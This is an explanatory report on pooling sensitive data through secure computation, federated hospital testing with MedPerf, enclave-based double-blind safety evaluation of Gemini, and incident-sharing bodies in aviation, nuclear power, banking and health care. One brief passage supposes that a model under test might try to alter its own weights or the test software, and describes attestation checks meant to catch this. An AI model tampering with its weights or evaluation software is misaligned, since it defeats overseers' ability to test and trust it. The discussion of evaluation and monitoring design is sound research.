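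*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the system. An employer opens a web page and fills in a spreadsheet with total earnings by gender and job category. The employer's browser masks each figure and sends the result to the university, along with an encrypted copy of the masks that only the council can read. The council later subtracts the masks from the university's total. Neither the university nor the council can read an employer's figures alone, but they could if they colluded. The system also does not calculate totals for fewer than five employers.

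One badly entered figure could ruin the total, and nobody would be able to find it afterwards. The designers therefore made each employer's own browser highlight suspicious entries before masking them. An employer that notices a mistake later can replace its spreadsheet until the session closes. These measures help an honest employer correct mistakes, but they can't catch a wrong figure that looks plausible.

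About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The project had needed two years to get that far, partly because the university had to build a system that staff with no technical training could use and explain the method to nervous companies. Running the system afterwards was cheap, although the university charged less than the usual price for its engineers. The main continuing burden is that the council has to decide on all its questions at the start of each round, because it can't go back to the data when it thinks of a new one.

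Some employers still wanted the university and the council to sign non-disclosure agreements, even though the masked figures meant nothing by themselves. Lapets and colleagues thought a "non-collusion agreement" with financial penalties would have protected the employers better, since only collusion could expose them.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council still uses the method to measure pay gaps every two years, according to its *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*. By the 2023 round, the gender pay gap had fallen from 30 to 21 cents on the dollar. Wojtanik (2023), in *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, calls this the first measured progress since reporting began in 2016. Participation is voluntary, so some of the change could reflect differences in which employers took part rather than changes in pay.

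Each employer also learns how it ranks against the others without learning who they are, which is probably one reason the studies have lasted. Boston University later adapted the system to measure how much businesses spend with local minority-owned suppliers.

### Estonia: linking tax and education records

In Estonia, 43% of the students who enrolled in information technology courses between 2006 and 2012 had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that employers were hiring students before they could graduate. To test this, researchers needed to link each student's education records to tax records, but tax secrecy law was an obstacle.

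*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes a study that used Sharemind, a system that splits every figure into three secret shares. Two government IT agencies and Cybernetica, the company that developed Sharemind, each held one share of each figure. The data included about 623,000 education records and 10.5 million tax records. The calculation was much more demanding than a sum because the three hosts had to match records to people without seeing either.

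The researchers applied to Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate for permission to process personal data. In January 2014 it replied that they didn't need permission, because the proposed design did not involve processing personal data. Legal scholars at the University of Göttingen agreed but warned against treating this as a general rule. Somebody would have to check the plan for each new study to confirm that it released only summaries. The inspectorate also ruled under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018, so a pool could not simply rely on the decision today.

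One step took place outside the encrypted system. The education ministry sent the tax authority a list of student ID numbers so it could pick out the right tax records. Sending the list did count as processing personal data and required a separate contract.

The agencies still wanted assurance after the regulator replied. The finance ministry's IT center reviewed the source code, but it had no cryptographers, so it relied on other researchers' review of the protocols. Lawyers drew up another contract in which the three hosts promised not to collude and agreed on a date for deleting the data. The agencies loaded the real records in March 2015, more than a year after the regulator's reply. Preparing the records for analysis took about 385 hours of computing, or 16 days.

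Mistakes were hard to notice and slow to fix. The software treated a student's income as missing if either of two sources was blank, so most students seemed to earn nothing. Fixing this took six days of computing, and an analyst then ran the old version of the program by accident, which added another eight. A third error mixed up the codes for whether students had graduated, were still studying or had quit. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so the statisticians noticed the error late, and some graphs were still wrong when the hosts shut the system down as agreed. With the data gone, nobody could correct them. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend publishing a few harmless totals during the calculation so that analysts can spot such errors sooner.

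The results cast doubt on the universities' theory. Undergraduates in information technology did not work more than other undergraduates, although master's students in the field worked more than other master's students.

In a rare comparison with a conventional method, the same statisticians repeated the analysis with anonymized records, leaving out anyone whose combination of characteristics was shared by fewer than three students. This removed 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group, and shifted estimates of how many students worked by 4% to 13%. A separate account, *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017), also reports substantial differences in estimated employment rates. For this question, secure computation was slower than anonymization but gave better answers.

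The Estonian statisticians have since used Sharemind to study students with special educational needs, according to Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study*.

### Sugar beets and COVID-19 warnings

*Secure MPC goes live* describes a Danish auction in January 2008 as the first large-scale practical use of secure computation. Farmers used it to trade contracts for growing sugar beets. Bids show what a contract is worth to each farmer, and the sugar company Danisco could have exploited that information in later negotiations. So Danisco, the growers' association and a research project shared the role of auctioneer, and none of them could read the bids alone. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* reports that 1,200 bidders took part, the computation took about half an hour and around 25,000 tons changed hands. Eight years later, Bogdanov and colleagues called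 it the longest continuously running application of its kind.

The COVID-19 system was much larger. Apple and Google had built software that let phones warn people who had been near someone infected, and health authorities wanted to know how well it was working. If the user consented, a phone added random noise to its answers and split them into two encrypted shares. The Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, processed one share, and the US National Cancer Institute processed the other. Health authorities received only totals. Because so many phones took part, the noise could hide each person's answers and still leave the totals usable.

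The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has since worked on a common protocol for this kind of measurement, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol. A related research group has been specifying the cryptography, and both specifications were still drafts in 2025. A finished standard would let a pool use widely reviewed software instead of commissioning its own, but the members would still have to agree on who runs the two servers.

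### What the projects had in common

The organizers usually already had a relationship with the members. Boston's employers had signed a pledge with the council, SCRAM's 25 firms belonged to the same information-sharing body, and Danisco already bought beets from the farmers. Researchers did much of the technical work, often with public or charitable funding. For AI labs, the Frontier Model Forum would be a natural organizer because it already has an information-sharing agreement with its six members. Hospitals might need a similar body they already trust.

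Agreement was slow almost everywhere. Boston spent two years preparing for sessions that last about two weeks, and Estonia's agencies spent more than a year on approvals and preparation for 16 days of data processing. A more recent American pilot had similar trouble even though it used only synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. *Secure Multiparty Computation*, from America's DataHub, reports that the team expected quick access to a bank's synthetic dataset, but the bank's terms restricted sharing it with other agencies, and the issue was still unresolved after about three months. After consulting lawyers, the team also concluded that 10 or 11 months was not enough time for institutions to approve new kinds of data agreements for these technologies.

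Those delays had more to do with lawyers' unfamiliarity with the technology than with any flaw in it, so later projects may go faster. The pilot's organizers also found that a company needs a business reason beyond better privacy before it will ask its lawyers to spend time on such a project.

The projects differed in whether members would have accepted a trusted operator instead. Some of SCRAM's companies probably would have refused because they feared a breach. In Denmark, the objection was partly that an outside consultancy would have been very expensive. In Boston, the employers might have accepted an operator, but the candidates for that role did not want the legal risk of holding the data. A body that pools records of AI incidents might also prefer not to hold them, even if every lab trusted it, because a court could order it to hand them over.

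Members do not always want the strongest protection available. One hospital the American team approached preferred to match patient records by secure hashing, which replaces names and other identifiers with scrambled codes. It knew a study in its city had already used the method.

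## How can one test be run on data or models that stay secret?

A tester can send a model to where the data are stored, or bring the model and the data together inside hardware that neither side can look into. Hospitals have used the first method, federated evaluation, to test dozens of models on patient scans that stayed on the hospitals' own computers. AI labs are unwilling to hand out their models, so a few have tried the second method, using secure enclaves. Either way, everyone uses the same test, so the results are much easier to combine than results from separate tests.

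### How MedPerf tests models inside hospitals

MedPerf is a free platform for testing medical AI, created by MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why hospitals rarely hand over data for such tests. The hospital must pay to prepare the records, and it risks data theft, a breach of privacy law and public anger. If the AI product succeeds, its developer may get most of the benefit.

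Each test has a benchmark committee, which can include doctors, regulators and patient groups. The data owners are mostly hospitals, and the model owners are researchers or companies. A test goes through six steps:

1. The committee chooses a medical task and sets the rules, such as which patients to include, how experts should label the data and how to score the models. It also supplies the software for preparing data and calculating scores. A MedPerf administrator approves the test.
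2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own data. The committee's software checks the data for faults and calculates summary statistics, which the hospital uses to register the dataset.
3. Each model owner packages its model in a container, a bundle of software that runs in the same way on different computers. If the model passes a compatibility test, the committee can admit it.
4. Each hospital downloads the models, reviews them for safety and runs them on its data.
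5. The scoring software compares the models' answers with the hospital's labels. The hospital reads the results and decides whether to upload them.
6. The platform combines the uploaded results and shares them under the committee's rules.

Only the summary statistics and the scores leave the hospital, and both need its consent. They contain far less information than the model updates that each site repeatedly sends out in federated training. The hospital can also disconnect its computer from the network during the test, which makes it easier to establish exactly what information left.

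The right to refuse an upload protects the hospital, but if the hospitals with the worst scores withhold them, the combined result will make the models look better than they are.

### The tumor segmentation challenge

MedPerf's main early use was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition between models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports the results of the 2022 round, which tested 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions across six continents, more than four times as many cases as an earlier competition used.

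The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's. It is twice the volume that both marked as tumor, divided by the sum of the two marked volumes. If the expert marks 100 units, the model marks 80 and their markings overlap on 72, the score is 144/180 = 0.8. When two experts outline the same tumor, comparing their outlines typically gives a score of about 0.83.

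The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but its results were clearly worse at several others. The leading models scored about the same at any given institution, but all of their scores varied much more between institutions, which a test at one site could not have revealed. A hospital's choice among these models would therefore have mattered less than whether its scans were of the kind they all handle badly.

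Even at institutions that had supplied training data, the best model failed badly on some scans. For example, it mistook signs of another disease for swelling around the tumor and missed a small growth separate from the main tumor. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an even larger gap from the same research initiative. One model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another, so the average of 79% would have misled both.

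### What went wrong in practice

Setting up the software at all the sites took several weeks. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organizers converted every model to another format. Some of the converted models then failed on some hospitals' graphics chips. Five institutions ran only some of the models, and four institutions were left out of the ranking. The organizers had to diagnose most faults from log files, emails and video calls. Running the models took less time. One graphics chip could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

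Labeling errors were a more worrying problem. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share the scans of 1,201 patients with the organizers, who found major errors in 125 of them (10.4%). Some outlines were blank, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the annotator had marked blood as tumor. The organizers could not inspect the other institutions' scans, which made up more than half of the total.

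Leaving out the faulty cases hardly changed the results, but this is only limited reassurance because the training data contained some of the same mistakes. A model that had learned to mark blood as tumor would score well wherever the hospital's expert had done the same.

The organizers also found a way to search for bad labels without looking at every scan. They ranked the cases by how well the hospital's outline matched that of a strong model. The worst-matching fifth contained 54.4% of the major errors, so about 28% of the cases in that group had one, compared with 10.4% overall. A hospital could run this check itself without showing anyone its scans. It would have to review the flagged cases rather than just delete them, because many would be scans that the expert labeled correctly and the model got wrong. Those are the most important cases to keep in a safety test.

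A follow-up study, FeTS 2.0, had signed up 51 institutions by August 2024. MLCommons calls data preparation a major bottleneck in such studies and says quality varies because each institution uses its own experts to label its scans. One remedy under consideration is to have a central group of experts label every institution's data remotely. That would make the labels more consistent, but outsiders would see the scans.

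### What federated evaluation leaves exposed

Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that sending models to hospitals creates a different risk, because a dishonest recipient could copy the model or try to reconstruct patient data it was trained on. MedPerf's standard terms can forbid this, which may be enough for a university that wants to publish its tumor model anyway. A lab that has spent heavily on a secret model will want stronger protection. Trask and colleagues know of no lab that has given an outside tester an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep the tester's questions private.

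MedPerf can also work with models that the owner offers only over the internet. The owner then keeps the model, but the hospital has to send patient data to the owner's service and must again rely on contracts and privacy law to protect the data.

The scores can expose the hospital too. A low score might mean that the model is poor, that the hospital has unusual patients or old scanners, or that its experts labeled the scans badly. A newspaper or a competing hospital may judge the hospital before anyone knows the cause. Publishing the scores under code numbers, as the tumor challenge did, protects a hospital only until somebody recognizes it from its location or number of cases.

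The hospitals could use secure aggregation to publish only the average and standard deviation. People could then see that a model's results vary between sites, which was the challenge's most useful finding, but they couldn't see where the model fails or why. Explaining the failures requires details about the patients and scanners, and privacy rules kept many of those details from the challenge's organizers too.

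### How an enclave proves what it is running

Enclaves are meant to stop the owner of a rented computer from reading the renter's data or running a different program from the one the renter requested.

To keep the owner from reading the data, the chip creates a temporary key whenever an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops.

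To show which program is running, the chip uses remote attestation. Trask and colleagues describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. During production, the manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over control. The fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
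3. A user sends the enclave a random number and asks for a report. The chip signs a report that contains this number, all the fingerprints and a new public key belonging to the enclave. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software that the user has agreed to.
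5. If everything matches, the user opens an encrypted connection with the enclave's public key and sends the data.

A fingerprint is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the developers publish source code that anyone can compile into an identical program with the same fingerprint. Users who can't do this themselves can rely on others, because one honest person who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution. However, chip makers keep the lowest layers of software secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those.

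Attestation also can't show that a program is harmless. If the software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip had signed its report and change the program. Enclaves therefore need operating systems modified to block remote logins, keyboards and screens. They also need programs that are restricted in where they can send data.

MedPerf began offering enclaves on Google's cloud in August 2026. According to Mitchell, the hospitals, the other participants and Google cannot see the patient data or the model's code during a test, and the system has to prove that it is running approved software before it gets access to any patient data. Tumor researchers from the FeTS initiative are using it. Model owners no longer have to give every hospital a readable copy of their model. But the test runs on Google's machines, so hospitals have to send their data there in encrypted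 form. Some hospitals joined MedPerf because their data would never leave the building.

### A first trial with nothing to hide

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial as the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organizations. The H100 is a chip for running large AI models, and the first of its type to support enclaves.

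Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own model. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, as a substitute for a confidential test. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither side owned the machine.

Each side first published a mock version of its secret material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used these to write the test program and submitted it for approval, along with rules about who could receive the result. Both organizations read the program and signed it. The enclave then received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

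With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. Either would be fast for a real test, but this one had only five questions, and the participants had no secrets to protect. Anthropic could read the institute's test program, and the researcher could see the full design of the model. In a real test, the lab and the tester might have objected to such access.

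### The double-blind test of Gemini

The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) introduced as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, founded AVERI to promote outside audits of AI labs, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

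The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety test that MLCommons administers privately. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) says that the first version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, and that MLCommons keeps some sets in reserve to replace old prompts. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In a separate run, Singapore's AI institute tested the same model with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

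An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud company. In a double-blind test, two customers put their secrets into the same enclave, so it must also protect them from each other. This is easy for a simple calculation. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer can agree on a short public program that compares two numbers and reveals only which is larger. They check that the enclave is running this program, and then each sends in a bank balance.

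A lab and a tester can't do quite the same, because their programs may contain trade secrets. The lab doesn't want to show exactly how it runs its model, and the tester may not want to show how it grades. But each needs to know that its own secrets won't leak through the other's hidden program.

Trask and colleagues get around this by letting both sides black out parts of their code. Even a secret program consists largely of ordinary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and its value comes from how the company combines them. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The tester then knows the lab's hidden code can't leak the prompts, without knowing what the code does.

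The full procedure has seven steps, which OpenMined's PySyft software coordinates:

1. The lab gathers its model and the code for running it, the tester gathers its prompts and grading code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on its software.
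4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to practice on.
5. Each side uploads its code, with any blacked-out parts, and its secret material.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, together with proof that the blacked-out parts follow the rules, and gives its approval.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose beforehand.

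Secrecy also depends on who receives the model's answers in the last step. If the lab could read them, hidden code could copy the prompts into the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in the Gemini test. Only AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and a few figures, and nobody published a safety score. The trial showed that the method can work, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model is.

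The test ran on one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU in a Google Cloud machine whose CPU used Intel's enclave technology, TDX. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's measurements.

### How far could the testers trust it?

The trial did not fully follow its design because some of Google's private code stayed in Gemini's software. Rebuilding the software entirely from public components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect the private code or check it against the agreed list. For that part of the software, protection against leaks depended on Google's good faith.

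Attestation had weaknesses too. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected fingerprints, but outsiders can't produce an identical copy because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to rely on the company under test to confirm that its own computer was working properly.

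The pilot's organizers could fix some of this by involving a third party. Google Cloud itself says that customers in heavily regulated industries may need third-party attestation. The 2024 trial avoided the conflict by using Microsoft's cloud, but a lab might be reluctant to put a valuable model on a rival's machines, even if the model is encrypted. An independent data center would probably suit both sides better.

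Physical attacks make the choice of data center more important. In 2025, security researchers showed that an attacker who can physically tamper with a server may be able to extract secrets from current enclaves by intercepting traffic between the processor and memory. These secrets can include the keys that sign attestation reports, and anyone with such a key could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. The chip makers broadly replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access.

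That reply may satisfy a bank that trusts its cloud company's guards, but it is less reassuring when the company under test also owns the building. In their 2026 report, Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory. The 2025 attacks suggest that this claim is too strong. Nothing suggests that Google attempted such an attack, and a large company would have a lot to lose if caught. But the protection comes partly from physical security and the company's concern for its reputation, not only from the chip.

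The next difficulty is that large models don't fit on one chip. If each parameter takes up one byte, an 80-gigabyte chip can hold at most 80 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 chips. Trask and colleagues plan to use clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections next. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned in 2024 that larger clusters create new ways for information to leak, for example through the timing of messages between chips.

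Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help in testing advanced models for hacking ability. If a model tried to alter its own weights or the test software, the fingerprints would no longer match and the machine would stop. The attestation they describe takes fingerprints only while the software is loading, so the enclave would also have to keep checking itself during the test.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle to a double-blind test than computing was. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. That might shorten the code review, but lawyers would still have to settle who may receive the results and what recipients may do with them.

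### Could secret tests feed a pool?

Suppose a national institute has 2,000 secret prompts, and six labs agree to let it test their models in enclaves. Each enclave counts the unsafe answers and sends the encrypted count to a final enclave, which adds up the counts, publishes a summary that everyone has agreed on, and privately sends each lab its own score.

If the six models give 8, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 127 unsafe answers, the combined failure rate is 180 in 12,000, or 1.5%, even though one model fails more than 6% of the time. The labs could instead agree to publish how many models failed more than 5% of the prompts. Regulators would then learn that there was one such model, but not which lab it belonged to. That lab would recognize itself from its private score, and the other five would know only that it was one of their rivals. With two or three labs, even this count could identify the lab,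 for the same reasons that totals do in small pools.

Such a pool would avoid most of the problems with adding up separate tests. Every model would get the same prompts and the same number of attempts, and the institute would know the denominator. A lab couldn't change its count after seeing it. The prompts would stay useful longer, since six labs could take the test without reading the prompts.

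Grading is harder to arrange. AVERI's staff could read Gemini's answers, but if the institute's staff did this for six labs, they would know every lab's results. The institute would then be a trusted operator, though it would never handle the models. A model could grade the answers inside the enclave instead, but the institutes' joint tests showed that model judges make many mistakes, and nobody outside the enclave could see those mistakes. The institute might read a random sample of answers without the labs' names, which would catch the worst grading errors but reduce secrecy somewhat. Even without the names, a model's writing style might identify its maker.

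The institute would also need to know that each lab was testing the model it sells. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but a lab could still load a more cautious model. Beers and Toner list protection against such swaps as a feature that future systems could include.

The labs would also have to agree on who pays. AVERI took no money for the Gemini test, and its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested two ways to fund audits on a larger scale. The industry could pay into a common fund, or companies could pay for their own audits without choosing the auditor. Either would suit a pool, since no lab should be able to pick a lenient tester for everyone.

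A similar method could produce figures from real use. In 2023, the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study its recommendation system without seeing its data. The researchers wrote their program using mock data, and Dailymotion approved it and ran it on the real records. They found that the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner think the same setup could reveal how often a chatbot gives toxic answers. If several labs ran one approved program on their usage logs, each could contribute its number of failures and number of runs, and a pool could add them. But Dailymotion could have rejected the researchers' question, and a lab that expected an embarrassing answer might do so.

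Neither the 2024 trial nor the Gemini test combined results from several labs, and none of the organizations involved has announced a joint run that would. The tumor challenge came closest in that it ran many teams' models on the same hidden data, but the hospitals received the models, and the organizers published a ranking.

The US government has begun to support research on these methods. In March 2026, CAISI, the government's AI testing center, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use PySyft and later tools to study how to test AI systems when the data, the model or the questions have to stay confidential for reasons such as trade secrets, data protection or national security. The findings will inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI's effects, such as how much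 it raises workers' productivity. The announcement does not name any labs or mention a plan to combine results from several labs.

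## What have information-sharing bodies in other industries achieved?

Information-sharing bodies in aviation, nuclear power and banking have persuaded companies or their staff to share records of failures for decades. Hospitals and the targets of cyberattacks also have national sharing systems that give contributors legal protection, but these systems have struggled to attract and keep contributors. The evidence that members of the successful bodies keep taking part is much stronger than the evidence that sharing prevents harm. Nearly all of these bodies depend on a trusted operator that can read what members send, rather than on cryptography.

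### Aviation: confidential reports from crews

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

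The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the program received no reports in its first six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not collect the reports itself, and proposed NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. AOPA also credits an FAA official with insisting on strong immunity for people who filed reports, so the change of operator may not have been the only reason reports started to arrive.

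NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others report unsafe events and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for clarification. The staff then cut off the strip with the reporter's name and return it as proof of filing. They put the most useful reports into a public database, without identifying details, and destroy the originals.

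An FAA regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or license suspension as long as the violation was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days, and the FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

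ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot fix the problems itself, so it sends each alert to somebody who can. After one alert, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them.

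These repairs are the best evidence that ASRS works. The number of reports is much less informative. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, and a rise can mean either that flying has become more dangerous or that crews have become more willing to report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against treating the reports as a valid statistical sample.

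### Aviation: flight data from airlines

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), launched in 2007, collects data from organizations instead of individuals. The FAA pays for it, but MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, analyzes the data and acts as an intermediary between the airlines and the FAA. The National Business Aviation Association says this arrangement reassures operators with privacy concerns (NBAA, 2017). By 2019, members included 47 airlines and 88 operators of business aircraft (NBAA, 2019).

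ASIAS's agreements with its members let it search millions of flight data records and written reports with identifying details removed from the reports. According to ASIAS, a board of government and industry members must authorize each analysis. This gives the airlines a say in how the program uses their data.

Members do not see one another's records. An airline can compare its own rate of, for example, terrain warnings or collision-avoidance alerts with the combined rate for all members, as *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* explains. If one airline gets far more terrain warnings than the others on the same approach, its own procedures are the likely cause, but if all of them get many, the approach may need redesigning. A working group examines problems that seem to affect the whole system and shares its findings with a national safety team, according to ASIAS.

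The fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021). Supporters of these programs often cite this fall, and MITRE quotes a former head of the FAA, who said that ASIAS had directly contributed to the country's safety record. But ASIAS started only near the end of that period. MITRE also links the fall to regulation, new technology and earlier programs such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which airlines commit to specific safety improvements. Flight Safety Foundation describes ASIAS as a spin-off of CAST. The fall is therefore mainly evidence for studying accidents and acting on the findings, and provides little evidence about whether pooling flight data adds much.

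### Nuclear power: ratings that other chief executives see

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and rate plants, and INPO shares the results with the other utilities but not with the public. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), chief executives representing every American nuclear station meet several times a year, and they must attend the meeting where they discuss the plant evaluations.

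INPO relies on executives knowing whose plant did badly, whereas ASIAS hides each airline's identity from the others. The chairman of American Electric Power, which owned a nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at the nuclear station but knew less about the coal-fired units.

The utilities accepted this pressure because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* similarly explains that the industry supported INPO because it recognized that one utility's actions affect every other. The NRC kept its legal duty to oversee the plants, so INPO added to government regulation rather than replacing it.

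In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of how standards, operations and management changed at nuclear plants after Three Mile Island, Rees judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. It is harder to tell how much of the change INPO caused, because the government and the utilities were responding to the same accident. INPO's evaluations are also private, so outsiders can't check whether plants with bad ratings improved faster after their executives had to face their peers.

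Accounts of INPO often also say that a plant's rating affects what it pays the industry's mutual insurer. That would give executives a reason to care about the rating even if they felt no shame about a poor one. But Claims Journal credits the executives' involvement and the private reviews, not costly penalties. The size of any insurance effect is unclear.

Devanney, a critic of INPO who writes about nuclear power, argues that the big utilities control it and have little reason to welcome new competitors. A plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and Devanney also considers INPO a bloated monopoly that never weighs safety against cost. The complaint about cost will not persuade everyone, since others can weigh the two. Control by established companies is a more serious problem for AI, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body whose rules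 could also bind smaller developers.

### Banking: anonymous losses

Banks use the term "operational losses" for money lost through fraud, computer failures, mistakes and lawsuits, rather than through bad loans. Very large operational losses are rare at any single bank, so a bank's own records are a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. In the early 2000s, more than a dozen large banks decided to pool their records through a nonprofit, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX).

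*New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture* reports that the venture's founders based it in Switzerland because of the country's privacy and confidentiality laws. Regulators were then drafting Basel II, international rules that would require banks to hold capital against operational losses. Banks therefore needed good estimates of those losses, whether or not they cared about helping each other.

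ORX members upload their losses anonymously every quarter. In return, they can compare themselves with other banks, calculate how much capital they need and estimate what a disaster might cost, according to ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange*. All members have to follow the same reporting rules. ORX's *Setting the standards for reporting operational risk losses across the financial sector* (2025) notes that non-members use the rules too.

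After five years, ORX had 36 members and records of 63,554 loss events totalling €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* now covers more than 80 banks and over €500 billion in losses. This growth suggests that banks find the data worth the effort of contributing, but it does not show that sharing reduces their losses.

ORX is the body described here that most resembles a numerical pool of AI incidents, because its members are competitors that contribute figures about their own failures. Banks' figures are much easier to compare than AI labs' would be. A loss of €1 million means the same thing at two banks, whereas one lab may record an event as an incident that another would record as a near miss.

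### Health care: popular advisers and a neglected database

A 2005 law allowed American hospitals to share reports of harm and near misses with Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), which analyze the reports and advise their members. Most PSOs are private. Under the law, material that a hospital prepares for a PSO is confidential, and most of it cannot be used in court. The law also called for a national database to combine what the PSOs collect.

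*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a study by the US health department's inspector general, found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO. Of these, 97% found it valuable and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent harmful events. One hospital said it had found and dealt with a malfunctioning device after its PSO warned members about it.

The inspector general did not verify these answers, and national figures are less encouraging. Among hospitalized patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, 27% suffered harm from their care in 2008 and 25% in 2018. This doesn't prove that PSOs are useless, since most participating hospitals had belonged to one for five years or less.

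One of the most valued services of patient safety organizations (PSOs) is the "safe table", which involves no database. Staff from several hospitals meet in confidence to discuss what went wrong and how to prevent it. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding these meetings, and that hospitals hesitant to submit reports will still talk in a protected setting.

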